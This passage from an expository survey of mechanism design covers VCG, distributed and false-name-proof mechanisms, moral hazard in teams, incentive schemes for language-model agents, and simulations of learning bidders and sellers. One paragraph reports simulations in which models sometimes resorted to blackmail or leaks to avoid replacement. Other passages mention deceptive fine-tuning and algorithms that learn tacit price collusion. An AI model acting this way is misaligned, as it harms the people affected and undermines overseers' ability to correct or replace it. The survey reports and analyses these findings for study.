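Ordinary rounding can violate this condition. In another of Nisan's examples, 12 items are for sale, three agents each offer 7 for four items, and four agents each offer 5.9 for three items. The algorithm rounds every offer down to a multiple of one-seventh of the highest offer. That step is 1, so the group of three wins by 21 steps to 20. If one of its members raises its offer to 7.1, the step grows to about 1.014, and the other two members' offers round down to six steps each. The group, including the agent that raised its offer, then loses by 19 to 20. Briest and colleagues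 solved this by running the algorithm with many different step sizes, all powers of two, and keeping the best result. Their mechanism is truthful and gets as close to the optimum as the designer wants, although the running time grows as the required precision increases.

### Goals that VCG cannot reach

VCG maximises a sum of values, but a designer may have another goal, such as finishing the last of several tasks as early as possible. Nisan and Ronen studied machines that each know how long they would take to do each task. Giving each task to the machine that is fastest at it, and paying that machine the second-fastest time, is truthful. But one machine may end up with all the work, so with *n* machines, finishing every task can take up to *n* times as long as necessary.

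Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a finishing time less than twice the best possible, even with unlimited computing power. They conjectured that for *n* machines the lowest factor such a mechanism can guarantee is *n*, and *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023) confirmed this. For two machines, they improved on the factor of two with a truthful randomised mechanism whose expected finishing time is at most 1.75 times the best possible.

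A designer who can measure how long the work takes and pay afterwards can avoid the limit. Suppose machine 1 needs 10, 30 and 45 minutes for three tasks, and machine 2 needs 100, 60 and 100. The best schedule gives the second task to machine 2 and the others to machine 1 and finishes after 60 minutes. The designer pays each machine for the time it worked, minus the finishing time for the whole job. The payment for time worked cancels the machine's own cost, so its payoff is minus the finishing time.

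If machine 1 tries to avoid the third task by claiming it would take 200 minutes, the job finishes after 100 minutes. If it claims to need only 4 minutes for the second task, it gets all three tasks and takes 85 minutes. Either lie lowers its own payoff. The designer can also add to each machine's payment the best finishing time the others could have achieved without it, so that an honest machine never loses by taking part. The mechanism still has to find the best schedule, which is NP-hard, and using an approximation can again make lying profitable.

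### Limits on messages

These mechanisms still rely on a centre, whereas *distributed algorithmic mechanism design* studies mechanisms in which the network itself does the calculation. In *Sharing the Cost of Multicast Transmissions*, Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and Shenker proposed four measures of the burden on a network: the total number of messages, the largest number of messages on any one link, the size of the largest message, and the computation at each node. Limiting only the number of messages would not be enough, since a node could pack everything it had received into one very large message.

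The problem is to decide who receives a film sent through a tree of links, and what each user pays. Suppose two users at the same node value the film at 5 and 2, and the link to them costs 6. Sending the film creates a surplus of 1. Under the *marginal cost* mechanism, a form of VCG, each user pays their value minus the amount by which the surplus would fall without that user. The users therefore pay 4 and 1, a total of 5, which doesn't cover the cost of 6.

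The *Shapley value* mechanism instead splits the cost of each link equally among the users who receive the film through it. Here each user's share is 3, so the user who values the film at 2 drops out. The other user's share then rises to 6, and that user drops out too. This mechanism always covers its costs, but here nobody gets the film, even though it is worth more than it costs to send.

The two mechanisms also require very different numbers of messages. For marginal cost pricing, two messages per link are enough, no matter how many users there are. Each node sends the surplus of its branch towards the source, counting any branch with a negative surplus as zero. The source then sends back the smallest surplus on the path to each user. A user who receives the film pays what it is worth to them minus that surplus, or nothing if the surplus is higher. Under the Shapley value mechanism, the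 cost shares change whenever a user drops out, and the obvious algorithm then starts again. Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that, for a natural class of algorithms, the number of messages must in the worst case grow with the square of the size of the network.

### Prices inside the internet's routing protocol

The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, which exchange routing information through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). In *A BGP-based Mechanism for Lowest-Cost Routing*, Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and colleagues showed how BGP could also calculate VCG prices. In their model, each network has a private cost for every packet it carries for others. For each of these packets, it receives that cost plus however much more the cheapest route that avoids it would cost than the route used.

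In their example, a packet from X to Z passes through B, at a cost of 2, and D, at a cost of 1, for a total of 3. The best alternative goes through A and costs 5. B and D are each paid their own cost plus the difference of 2, so B gets 4 and D gets 3. A packet from Y to Z passes only through D, at a cost of 1. The best alternative goes through B, X and A and costs 9, so D gets 9.

Each network can find these prices without a map of the whole internet. It keeps a table of routes and prices, and sends the table to its neighbours whenever an entry changes. A's table lets X find a detour to Z that avoids D and costs 5. X's table then lets B find one that costs 7, and B's table lets Y find the one that costs 9. Every price starts at infinity and falls as the network learns of cheaper detours. The networks need no messages beyond those BGP already sends, although the messages are longer.

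Feigenbaum and colleagues calculated the prices on a map of 5,773 real networks, setting each network's cost to 1. The average price was 1.44 and the highest was 9, because most routes had a close substitute. The longest route had 8 hops and the longest detour had 11, so the prices would have taken little longer to settle than the routes. But the model does not account for the commercial reasons that often lead real networks to choose routes other than the cheapest.

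VCG prices give the networks no reason to lie about their costs, but the networks also calculate the prices and track what they owe, so they could still gain by cheating. For example, Y could run a different program and record a debt to D of 1 instead of 9.

### Making every step worth following

Shneidman and Parkes called the missing property *faithfulness*. A specification is faithful if no agent gains by departing from it when reporting information about itself, passing on messages or doing calculations. A truthful mechanism with a trusted centre only has to meet the requirement on reporting, because its agents do nothing else.

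*M-DPOP* (Petcu, Faltings and Parkes, 2008) presents a faithful version of VCG for problems in which each decision concerns only some of the agents. It adapts DPOP, an existing algorithm for agents that cooperate. Suppose Bob has to meet Alice and Cory separately today. Bob doesn't mind which meeting comes first, but Alice and Cory do. Each of the three has a software agent.

| | Morning | Afternoon |
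|---|---|---|
| Alice's value for meeting Bob | 6 | 1 |
| Cory's value for meeting Bob | 5 | 2 |

The agents first arrange themselves in a tree, here with Alice's agent at the top, Bob's below it and Cory's at the bottom. In larger problems the tree has several branches. Agents in different branches can work in parallel because no constraint links them (*Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making*, 2014).

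Cory's agent sends Bob's agent Cory's values, which are 5 for the morning and 2 for the afternoon. Bob's agent works out that Cory will get the afternoon, worth 2, if Alice's meeting is in the morning, and the morning, worth 5, if it is in the afternoon. It sends these two figures to Alice's agent, which adds Alice's own values and gets 6 + 2 = 8 for the morning and 1 + 5 = 6 for the afternoon. Alice's agent chooses the morning and sends the decision down the tree.

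To find the payments, the agents solve the problem again for each person, leaving out that person's preferences. Without Alice's preferences, Cory would meet Bob in the morning and get 5 instead of 2, so Alice owes 3. Bob's and Cory's agents do this calculation without Alice's agent, because it would gain by reporting the 5 as a 2. Without Cory's preferences, Alice would still get the morning, so Cory owes nothing. Bob also owes nothing. The only central authority the system needs is a bank to collect the money.

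Bob's agent could pass on false figures that made the two meetings swap places. The total for Alice and Cory would then fall from 8 to 6, and Bob would owe 2. His agent could also distort its part of the calculation of Alice's payment, but Bob would gain nothing, because the money goes to the bank. Petcu and colleagues proved that no agent can gain by departing from any step as long as the others follow the algorithm, whatever their preferences. That condition makes honesty an equilibrium instead of a dominant strategy. Bob's agent also has no reason to get Alice's payment right, so a small bribe from Alice could be enough to make it change the amount.

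Solving the problem again for every agent would be slow in a large system, but some of the earlier work remains valid. For example, Cory's first message doesn't depend on Alice, so Bob's agent can reuse it. M-DPOP avoided up to 87% of the repeated work in tests on meeting schedules, but only about 20% in highly connected problems, where most decisions affect each other.

In some tests, the payments to the bank reached 35% of the solution's total value. As in the slot auction, sharing this money equally among the agents would give them a reason to inflate each other's payments. A later version, *BB-M-DPOP*, returns part of the money without creating this incentive. *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (2013) extends the idea to control systems in which a leader makes one decision for many followers. Because their private costs may be complicated functions,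 the followers help with the calculation instead of reporting everything to the leader.

### One agent under several names

M-DPOP assumes that everyone knows who the agents are, but a program can often create new identities with almost no effort. Suppose one agent values two items together at 10 and either one alone at nothing, while a rival values the pair at 8. If both report their values truthfully, VCG gives the pair to the first agent, which pays 8.

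The rival can instead use two names, each bidding 10 on a different item. These bids add up to 20, so the two names win. Each name pays the best total the other bidders could get without it, minus their total at the chosen outcome. Both totals are 10, so each name pays nothing. The rival gets both items free, and the value of the outcome falls from 10 to 8.

The same trick works in routing. The owner whose link costs 2 can present it as two links in a row that cost 1 each. The buyer pays each supposed link its cost of 1 plus the 3 that it saves the buyer, so the owner gets 8 instead of 5. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) is about designing mechanisms that prevent this when a buyer must hire a team of suppliers.

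A mechanism is *false-name-proof* if an agent does best by bidding honestly under a single name. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no mechanism for general combinatorial auctions is both false-name-proof and efficient. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) describes how much efficiency must be lost. Iwasaki and colleagues showed that, under a mild condition, a false-name-proof mechanism for *m* items can't guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the highest possible total value, or about 18% for ten items. If agents can also abandon some of their names after seeing the result, the limit falls to 1/*m*, or 10% for ten items.

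A simple rule reaches the lower limit by selling all the items as one bundle to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. An extra name can then only raise the price that its owner pays. In the example, the first agent gets the pair for 8, as it should. But if ten agents each wanted a different item and all placed the same value on the one they wanted, nine would get nothing.

These are worst-case limits, and an attacker who doesn't know the other bids can lose money by attacking VCG. If the first agent had valued the pair at 15, the rival's two names would have won and paid 5 each, a total of 10 for items worth 8 to the rival. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) therefore analyses the problem for agents that know only the probabilities of the others' values. Another defence is to verify identities or charge for them. In the original example, the fee for a second name would have to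 exceed the rival's gain of 8. If the designer can't tell a second name from a new agent, every agent has to pay that fee, including honest agents with less than 8 to gain.

### Agents that lie together

Checking identities doesn't help if the two names belong to different agents. Suppose two agents want one item each and value it at 4. If they agree to bid 10 each, they win both items for nothing, just as the rival did, even though the agent that wants the pair values it at more than their combined 8. A truthful mechanism guarantees only that an agent can't gain by lying on its own.

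Collusion also defeats the marginal cost mechanism for sending films. If the users with values of 5 and 2 both report 6, the surplus appears to be 6, and neither pays anything towards the link. The Shapley value mechanism is *group strategyproof*, so no group of users can all gain by lying. If both report 6, each pays 3, and the user with a value of 2 loses 1. This protection fails if users can pay each other. The user with a value of 5 could give the other 1.50, and each would end up 0.50 better off than if nobody received the film. The lie also produces the efficient outcome here.

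Timing the machines' work in the scheduling example can also help prevent collusion. *On Scheduling Mechanisms Beyond the Worst Case* (2022) cites a construction by Penna and Ventre that uses such checks to resist collusion and still finds the best outcome for a wide range of problems, including scheduling. The construction requires that the designer can observe work that reveals the agents' costs. No similar check is available for the two agents that bid 10 each, because their values of 4 remain private even after they receive the items.

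## Theorems on agents whose aims are unknown or set by rival owners

An agent built on a language model gets its objective from training, so it fits neither of the cases covered so far. The developer chooses which behaviour to reward but can't be sure what the agent has come to aim for, as with the travellers trained only in light traffic. Its aims are private information to the designer, as they would be if a rival had built it. But unlike a rival, the agent can't refuse to take part, and its rewards are numbers the designer can set at no cost.

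The agent's actions may be hidden too. A designer who runs several agents often sees only the finished work and can't tell which agent contributed what. Economists call this *moral hazard*, or hidden action.

### Hidden effort in a team

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, asked whether a team can share its output so that every member puts in the efficient amount of effort. Suppose two agents write a program together, and its value is the sum of their efforts. An effort of *a* costs an agent *a*²/2, perhaps in computing time it could have used elsewhere. Ideally, each chooses an effort of 1. The program is then worth 2, each agent bears a cost of 0.5, and the surplus is 1. But if they split the value equally, each keeps only half of what its extra effort adds, so each chooses only 0.5 and the surplus falls to 0.75.

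No other way of dividing the value works either. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a proof that also covers rules with sudden jumps in pay. Suppose a rule led both agents to choose an effort of 1. An agent that cut its effort to 0.9 would save 0.095, and the program's value would fall to 1.9. To deter this, the rule must cut that agent's pay by at least 0.095. But the designer sees only the program's value and can't tell which agent cut its effort, so the rule must cut both agents' pay by that much, or at least 0.19 in total. If the agents always divide the whole value between them, their total pay falls by only 0.1, so at least one agent gains by cutting its effort.

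An outsider can remove the obstacle by paying each agent 0.9 if the program is worth at least 2 and nothing otherwise, and keeping the rest. An agent that works is left with 0.4, and one that slacks gets nothing. Holmstrom suggested that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships. But under this scheme it is also an equilibrium for both agents to do nothing, because if one does nothing, the other would have to spend 2 to earn 0.9. The outsider could also profit by paying one agent 1 to slack, since it keeps 0.2 if the team succeeds but 1.9 if the team just misses the target.

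The theorem also assumes that agents care only about their average pay. Rasmusen (1987) pointed out that the result can fail when agents are risk averse. For example, the agents could agree to toss a coin whenever output falls short, with the loser paying the winner a large sum. These payments sum to zero, but risk-averse agents would work to avoid the toss.

When one owner runs both agents and rewards are only scores, the owner can credit each agent with the program's full value. Each agent then chooses an effort of 1. As with VCG payments, the budget constraint matters only when rewards are real money.

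### Honesty and obedience together

Bergemann and colleagues allow an agent's abilities to be private as well as its aims. The agent first reports both. The mechanism then gives it a recommended plan and a schedule of rewards, which can include outright prohibitions. Next, the agent learns something about the situation and acts.

An agent can misreport its aims in any way, but it can only understate its abilities. For example, an agent that can translate Japanese can fail a translation test on purpose, but one that can't has no way to pass. The designer therefore has fewer lies to deter when abilities are unknown than when aims are.

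The revelation principle still holds, but agents in the direct mechanism must follow their recommendations as well as report honestly. The designer has to secure honesty and obedience together, because an agent may gain by lying and then disobeying even if it would gain nothing by doing only one of them.

Suppose an agent inspects a machine part that is equally likely to be sound or broken, and then keeps or replaces it. Only the agent sees the part's condition. It gets 1 for the right choice and 3 for choosing the option it favours. The designer asks which option it favours and offers a bonus of 3 for the other one, so that an agent that answers honestly gets the same 3 from either option. The table gives the average payoff of an agent that favours replacing.

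| | Makes the right choice | Always replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 4 | 3.5 |
| Claims to favour keeping | 4 | 6.5 |

The agent gains nothing by lying and then making the right choice, and it loses by reporting honestly and then disobeying. But if it lies and then makes the wrong choice, it collects a bonus for doing what it wanted to do anyway. Other bonuses that depend only on the agent's report and choice don't help, because any that are large enough to make both kinds of agent obey after an honest report also give at least one kind a reason to lie. The designer needs another source of information, such as a later check on the part or a second agent.

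### Scoring agents on reports about each other

Agents' private information is often correlated. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) shows how an auctioneer can exploit this. The seller adds to each bidder's payment a bet on the other bidders' reports, with odds that depend on the bidder's own report. The odds are set so that the bet breaks even on average if the bidder reports honestly and loses money on average if the bidder lies. Under conditions that the paper characterises exactly, the seller earns as much on average as if it knew every bidder's value.

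Bergemann and colleagues use the same idea to control what agents do. Their numerical example fits two agents deciding together whether to launch a job. Half the time, the job is safe and both agents see a green light. Otherwise it is unsafe, and one agent, picked at random, sees red while the other sees green. They should launch only if both see green, but each always prefers to launch, so an agent that sees red would like to report green.

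An agent that sees green believes there is a 2/3 probability that the other agent also sees green. An agent that sees red is certain that the other sees green. The designer scores each report by how well the matching belief predicts the other agent's report. The score is twice the probability of the other agent's report under that belief, minus the sum of the squared probabilities of green and red.

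| | Other agent reports green | Other agent reports red |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports green | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports red | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that sees red scores 1 if it reports red and 7/9 if it lies. An agent that sees green averages 5/9 if it is honest and 1/3 if it lies. The designer also subtracts the benefit each agent itself gets from launching, and prohibits any action other than the recommended one. Honesty and obedience are then an equilibrium, and the agents launch exactly when they should.

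Bergemann and colleagues prove that such rewards can implement any rule the agents can carry out, provided there are at least two agents and a finite number of types, and each type has different beliefs about the other agents. The rewards must also be free and unbounded, because the scores have to outweigh anything an agent could gain by lying. In the example, honesty raises the average score by 2/9, so if a lie could be worth 10 to an agent, the designer has to multiply the scores by at least 45. If two types instead put the chance of a green report at 50% and 51%, honesty raises the average score by only 0.0002. The multiplier then has to be 50,000, and the second type's reward swings by 2,000 depending on what the other agent reports.

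Few companies would let an agent accept such bets on their behalf. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2002) cites a proof by Robert that Cremer and McLean's result fails if bidders are risk averse or can lose only a limited amount. Training scores have no such limit, but raising the multiplier also makes them noisier. An agent learning by trial and error would need about 40,000 honest reports to estimate an advantage of 10 with a standard error of 5.

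The designer also has to know what each type believes. If an agent that sees green thinks the chance that the other agent also sees green is above 5/6, rather than 2/3, it does better to report red. Bergemann and colleagues describe 2026 experiments in which Qiu and colleagues had an expert model estimate how well one model's answer predicts another's. Training on the resulting scores recovered most of the accuracy that models had lost through deceptive fine-tuning.

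Scores can't separate two agents that hold the same beliefs but want different things. In *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, Heifetz and Neeman (2006) studied families of probability distributions that include every mixture of their members. They showed that if beliefs fail to reveal preferences under even one distribution in such a family, full surplus extraction is impossible under almost all of them.

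The launch example also has a dishonest equilibrium alongside the honest one. If one agent always reports red and the other always reports green, neither can raise its score by changing only its own report, and the job never runs.

### Making one agent's reward depend on another's action

When agents have opposing biases, a designer may be able to play them off against each other. Suppose two agents each set the temperature in half of a server room. Both can see that the right temperature today is 20°C, but the designer can't. One agent wants its half 2 degrees warmer than that, and the other wants its half 2 degrees cooler. Each agent's loss is the square of the gap between its setting and the one it wants, so they choose 22°C and 18°C.

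Now the designer fines each agent 4.5 times the square of the difference between the two settings. Each agent's best setting then depends on the other's, and in equilibrium they choose 20.2 and 19.8. A large enough fine brings both settings as close to 20 as the designer wants.

This works because the biases are equal and opposite, so the agents' settings meet midway, at the right temperature. If the second agent wanted its half 4 degrees cooler, the same fines would bring the settings together at the wrong temperature. The designer can correct this by fining the second agent more heavily if it knows that the second agent's bias is always opposite to the first's and twice as large.

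| Biases in degrees | Multiplier for each agent's fine | Settings when 20°C is right |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | none | 22 and 18 |
| +2 and −2 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 20.2 and 19.8 |
| +2 and −4 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 19.3 and 18.7 |
| +2 and −4 | about 2.8 and 6.2 | 20.3 and 19.7 |
| +2 and +2 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 22 and 22 |

Bergemann and colleagues give a formula for the rewards that applies whenever the biases lie on a known curve along which one falls as the other rises. The equilibrium is unique, and the designer doesn't need to know where on the curve the biases are. With the rewards in the second and fourth rows, the settings differ by a tenth of the difference between the biases. The difference between the settings and the curve together determine both biases, and the formula uses that difference to cancel them. This fits Holmstrom's earlier conclusion that competition between agents is useful only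 for the information it extracts.

The assumption that biases lie on a known curve is a strong one. Two copies of one model may well share a bias, as in the last row, in which case they agree on the wrong temperature and are not fined. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on a curve, and they leave open how best to couple rewards in that case.

### Whether language models have stable aims

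*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that a supervisor agent that hands out subtasks is in the position of an employer. The supervisor may not know what a sub-agent wants (adverse selection, or hidden type) or what it did (moral hazard). Sub-agents see material that the supervisor doesn't, nobody can easily read their aims from their parameters, and their explanations may leave out the reasoning behind a decision. A human supervisor might need longer to read everything the sub-agents see than to do the job, and a supervising model with the same context window as its sub-agents can't take in all of their material at once.

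These gaps in knowledge are harmless if the sub-agents share the supervisor's goal. As evidence that they may not, the paper cites simulations in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

The paper considers the objection that even people don't consistently maximise anything, so there is little reason to expect language models to. It replies that assuming rationality is a deliberate simplification, and may suit language models better than people because developers explicitly train the models to optimise an objective. But a model trained on one objective doesn't necessarily pursue the same aims in every setting.

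In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either with no context or as part of a task such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same across tasks, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a group voting problem. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other.

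Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Mazeika and colleagues, which found that larger models made more consistent choices. However, Trhlik and colleagues found that the most capable of their five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its rankings of countries the most from task to task, while the smallest changed them the least. These findings can both be true if larger models are more consistent within a task but adapt more to each task.

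Bergemann and colleagues suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt. The theorems then remain valid, but the designer has to know more. In the server room, the designer would need to know the curve for every prompt the agents might receive. The problem also affects agents that bid for their owners. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that the preferences elicited from language models depend on how the question is asked, and advises checking them against human judgements where possible. Under VCG, an agent does best by reporting its value honestly, but the mechanism can't correct a value that changes with the wording of a question.

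### Owners who choose which agent to deploy

Owners can also respond to a mechanism by deploying a different agent. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a separate game, the *agent design game*. Each owner picks a model, prompt and tools, and its payoff depends on what the other owners pick.

In the main example, two owners deploy agents to negotiate a contract. Each owner chooses a costly or a cheap model, and the second owner can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool adds slightly to the deal's value, but less than it costs, and it gives the second owner a larger share. Each cell gives the first owner's payoff and then the second's.

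| Second owner's choice | First owner picks the costly model | First owner picks the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Costly model | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap model | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Costly model with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap model with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Using the cheap model is a dominant strategy for the first owner, and using it with the tool is a dominant strategy for the second. Each gets 3.90, although both would do better with costly models and no tool.

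A *mediator*, such as the platform that hosts the negotiation, could ban the tool. Both owners would then choose cheap models, and their total payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest total in the table. A fee of 0.10 for using the tool would have the same effect, and nobody would pay it. But the second owner would get 3.85 instead of 3.90, so it would have a reason to oppose either measure unless the first owner shared some of its 0.72 gain.

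A mediator that can act for the owners could avoid this conflict without payments. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a type of mediator, introduced by Monderer and Tennenholtz, that chooses actions for whoever opts in. Suppose that if both owners opt in, the mediator deploys cheap models without the tool 94% of the time and gives the first owner the costly model the other 6%. If only one opts in, it deploys that owner's dominant choice. The owners average about 4.55 and 3.91 if both opt in, and an owner that stays out gets at most 3.90.

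Mediators can also help owners coordinate. In another example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two owners choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages. Both get −2 if their choices differ. If both choose language, the first owner gets 5 and the second gets 3, and if both choose the structured format, these payoffs are reversed. The mediator promises to pay 8 to any owner that chooses language when the other doesn't. Language is then a dominant strategy for both, so the mediator never has to pay, provided the owners believe that it would. If always choosing language seems unfair, the mediator can toss a coin and recommend one format to both. Neither owner gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, and each gets 4 on average, compared with 0.92 in the equilibrium where they randomise separately.

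Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied their analysis to recorded bargaining between 13 language models, most of them from 2024. They used each model's average payoff against each of the others as the payoffs in an agent design game. In the only equilibrium, the owners choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for owners who comply, would raise the total payoff by about 30%, or 20% after deducting the cost of the vouchers. These gains were calculated from the recorded payoffs, and no real owners took part.

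Restricting both owners to Google's Gemini models would raise their total payoff by about 11%, but only if the platform also excluded Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, there is a second equilibrium in which both owners choose it and their total payoff is lower than with no restriction.

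## Simulations of learning agents in networks and markets

Most of the theorems describe equilibria, but agents that learn by trial and error may take too long to reach one, settle on a bad one or never settle. Researchers have used simulations to find out which happens, first with routers and later with bidders and sellers.

### Routers that learn from past traffic

Wolpert and Tumer tested the difference objective on four simulated data networks of 5 to 18 routers. Packets entered in regular waves, and the cost of passing through a router depended on its average load over recent waves. Each router had a separate learner for each destination. A learner tried to minimise the cost of the whole wave minus what that cost would have been without any packets bound for the learner's destination. This approximates the difference objective, since it also removes other routers' packets to that destination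 and ignores effects on later waves.

Each learner recorded past loads on its outgoing links and the scores that followed. For each option, it found the past case with the most similar loads and predicted the same score. It then chose the option with the best predicted score.

Wolpert and Tumer compared these learners with an idealised form of shortest-path routing, in which each router picks the shortest route for its own packets. They gave the shortest-path routers the exact recent load on every router in the network, which real routers don't have. They tested four networks, including the six-traveller road network with and without the extra link.

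| Load | Shortest paths, no link | Shortest paths, with link | Learners, no link | Learners, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

At the highest load, the added link raised the average cost per packet by 21% under shortest-path routing but by less than 2% with the learning agents. Wolpert and Tumer tested 26 combinations of network, cost function and load across all four networks. Adding links raised the average cost in 18 of them under shortest-path routing and in 5 with the learning agents. They put the largest excess cost of shortest-path routing at 32%, although one row of their results has a gap of 41% (8.35 against 5.93).

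However, a version of the algorithm that knew every load in the network chose the route in about half of the learners' decisions. Without this help, the learners did about as well as shortest-path routing on the six-traveller network and worse on a larger network with more choices. The results therefore support the objective more strongly than they support the learning rule.

### Choosing a night at the bar

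A study of crowding changed only the objective, whereas the routing comparison had also changed the decision method. The study was based on the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994 and named after a bar in Santa Fe. As *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes it, people decide independently each week whether to go to the bar, knowing only past attendance. They enjoy it only if attendance stays below a threshold.

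Arthur's version of the El Farol problem, with 100 customers and 60 seats, is an easy test of learning. Challet showed in *Shedding light on El Farol* that average attendance settles at the comfortable level even if the customers are simple automata with no intelligence.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, made the problem harder. In their version, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights. A night with *x* agents adds *xe*<sup>−*x*/6</sup> to the week's total, and this contribution is highest, at about 2.2, when six agents attend. Because there are far too many agents for every night to go well, the best arrangement sends six agents to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh, for a total of about 13.2.

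Selfish agents would leave the crowded night. If each agent's objective is an equal share of its own night's value, an agent on the crowded night gets almost nothing and could get 0.31 by joining a night with six visitors. Agents keep moving until each night has 24 visitors and the total value is about 3.1. With the difference objective, an agent on the crowded night stays there because the same move would lower the total by 0.03.

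| Agent's objective | Weekly total in a typical run, week 2,000 | Weeks to reach the best total | Attendance figures the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of its night's value | 3.25 | never | its own night |
| Total for all seven nights | 6.01 | about 6,500 | all seven nights |
| Difference objective | 13.05 | about 200 | its own night |

The total and the difference objective are both aligned, and agents eventually reached the best outcome with either, but at different speeds, as the theory of learnability predicts. Agents given the total objective did well in small groups and worse as the group grew, while group size had no appreciable effect on agents given the difference objective.

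The bar problem is close to a best case, because a short formula gives the exact value a night would have had if one visitor had stayed away. Such a formula rarely exists for teams of language models.

### Bidders that learn to bid low

In markets, the agents' owners choose the objectives, and the designer controls only the rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two bidders that competed repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each. The bidders could bid any multiple of 0.05 up to 0.95. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the other bidder's bid in a second-price auction.

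Each bidder used *Q-learning*, a standard method of learning from rewards. A bidder keeps an estimate of each possible bid's long-run value. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After each auction, it moves the estimate for the bid it made a little towards the result.

If the two bidders met only once, the only equilibrium in either a first-price or a second-price auction would be for both to bid 0.95. In 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, the average price was 0.95 in second-price auctions but only 0.24 in first-price auctions.

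The theory of repeated games doesn't explain this gap. Bidders who meet repeatedly can keep bids low by threatening to bid 0.95 forever if anyone deviates. This works in both formats if they value the next auction at least about half as much as the current one. They can also take turns winning, which is easier to sustain in second-price auctions. These bidders also kept no record of past bids, so they couldn't have carried out such a threat.

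Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the gap to what happens after a bidder tries a different bid. Suppose both bidders in a first-price auction bid 0.30, so each wins half the time and gains 0.35 on average. One then tries 0.35, wins every time and gains 0.65. The other now gains nothing, experiments, and eventually bids 0.35 too, which reduces the average gain to 0.325 each. The bidders' estimates of the gain from bidding 0.30 date from when they were both doing so, so that bid still looks better and they drift back to it.

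In a second-price auction, a bidder that jumps from 0.30 to 0.80 still pays only 0.30 if the other bids 0.30, so it has no reason to lower its bid again. The other must then at least match 0.80 to win anything. In a first-price auction, the same jump would leave a gain of only 0.20, and the bidder would soon learn that 0.35 is better.

Further simulations ruled out some other explanations for the high prices in second-price auctions. Having a dominant strategy isn't the main reason. Bidding was still fully competitive without one, when the winner paid a mixture of the two bids that was mostly the lower bid. Starting the bidders at 0.40 made no lasting difference to second-price auctions if the bidders experimented enough. But when Banchio and Skrzypacz added an artificial pull towards lower bids, prices fell below the competitive level in second-price auctions too.

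The designer can remove most of the problem by changing what it tells bidders. After every first-price auction, Banchio and Skrzypacz told each bidder the lowest bid that would have won, and bids rose to about 0.90. This information let a bidder update its estimates for all bids instead of only the one it had made. If the other bidder bids 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing, so the estimate for 0.30 falls quickly and neither bidder returns to it.

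Google started giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. Because it made both changes at once, simply comparing revenue before and after would not separate their effects.

Whether the remedy works may also depend on the bidders' algorithms. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that owners could respond to the extra information by switching to algorithms that remember recent bids, which might learn to take turns. Adding a third bidder made collusion in first-price auctions harder to sustain, but collusion returned when the bidders gave more weight to the future.

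### Sellers that learn to price high

Sellers that remember past prices can punish a rival that undercuts them. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per period when both charge a high price and 6 when both charge the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the other earns 15 for one period, after which both charge the competitive price permanently. If a seller values a profit 90% as much when it comes one period later, keeping the high price is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 69. At 40%, the values are about 17 and 19, so the seller does better by undercutting.

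In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues studied whether Q-learning sellers would learn to collude. According to Banchio and Skrzypacz, the sellers that tracked past prices behaved like members of an implicit cartel. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that Q-learning sellers can reach prices above the competitive level without communicating, but that the stability of those prices depends on when the sellers move and what they can observe.

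One objection to this work is that Q-learning takes too long. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls the long training periods a practical barrier and adds that competitors may be able to exploit such agents. A shop that changed its price every hour would take 114 years to complete a million rounds. Training time is less of an obstacle in advertising, where Banchio and Skrzypacz estimate that a single large news site sells more than 25 million advertising slots a day.

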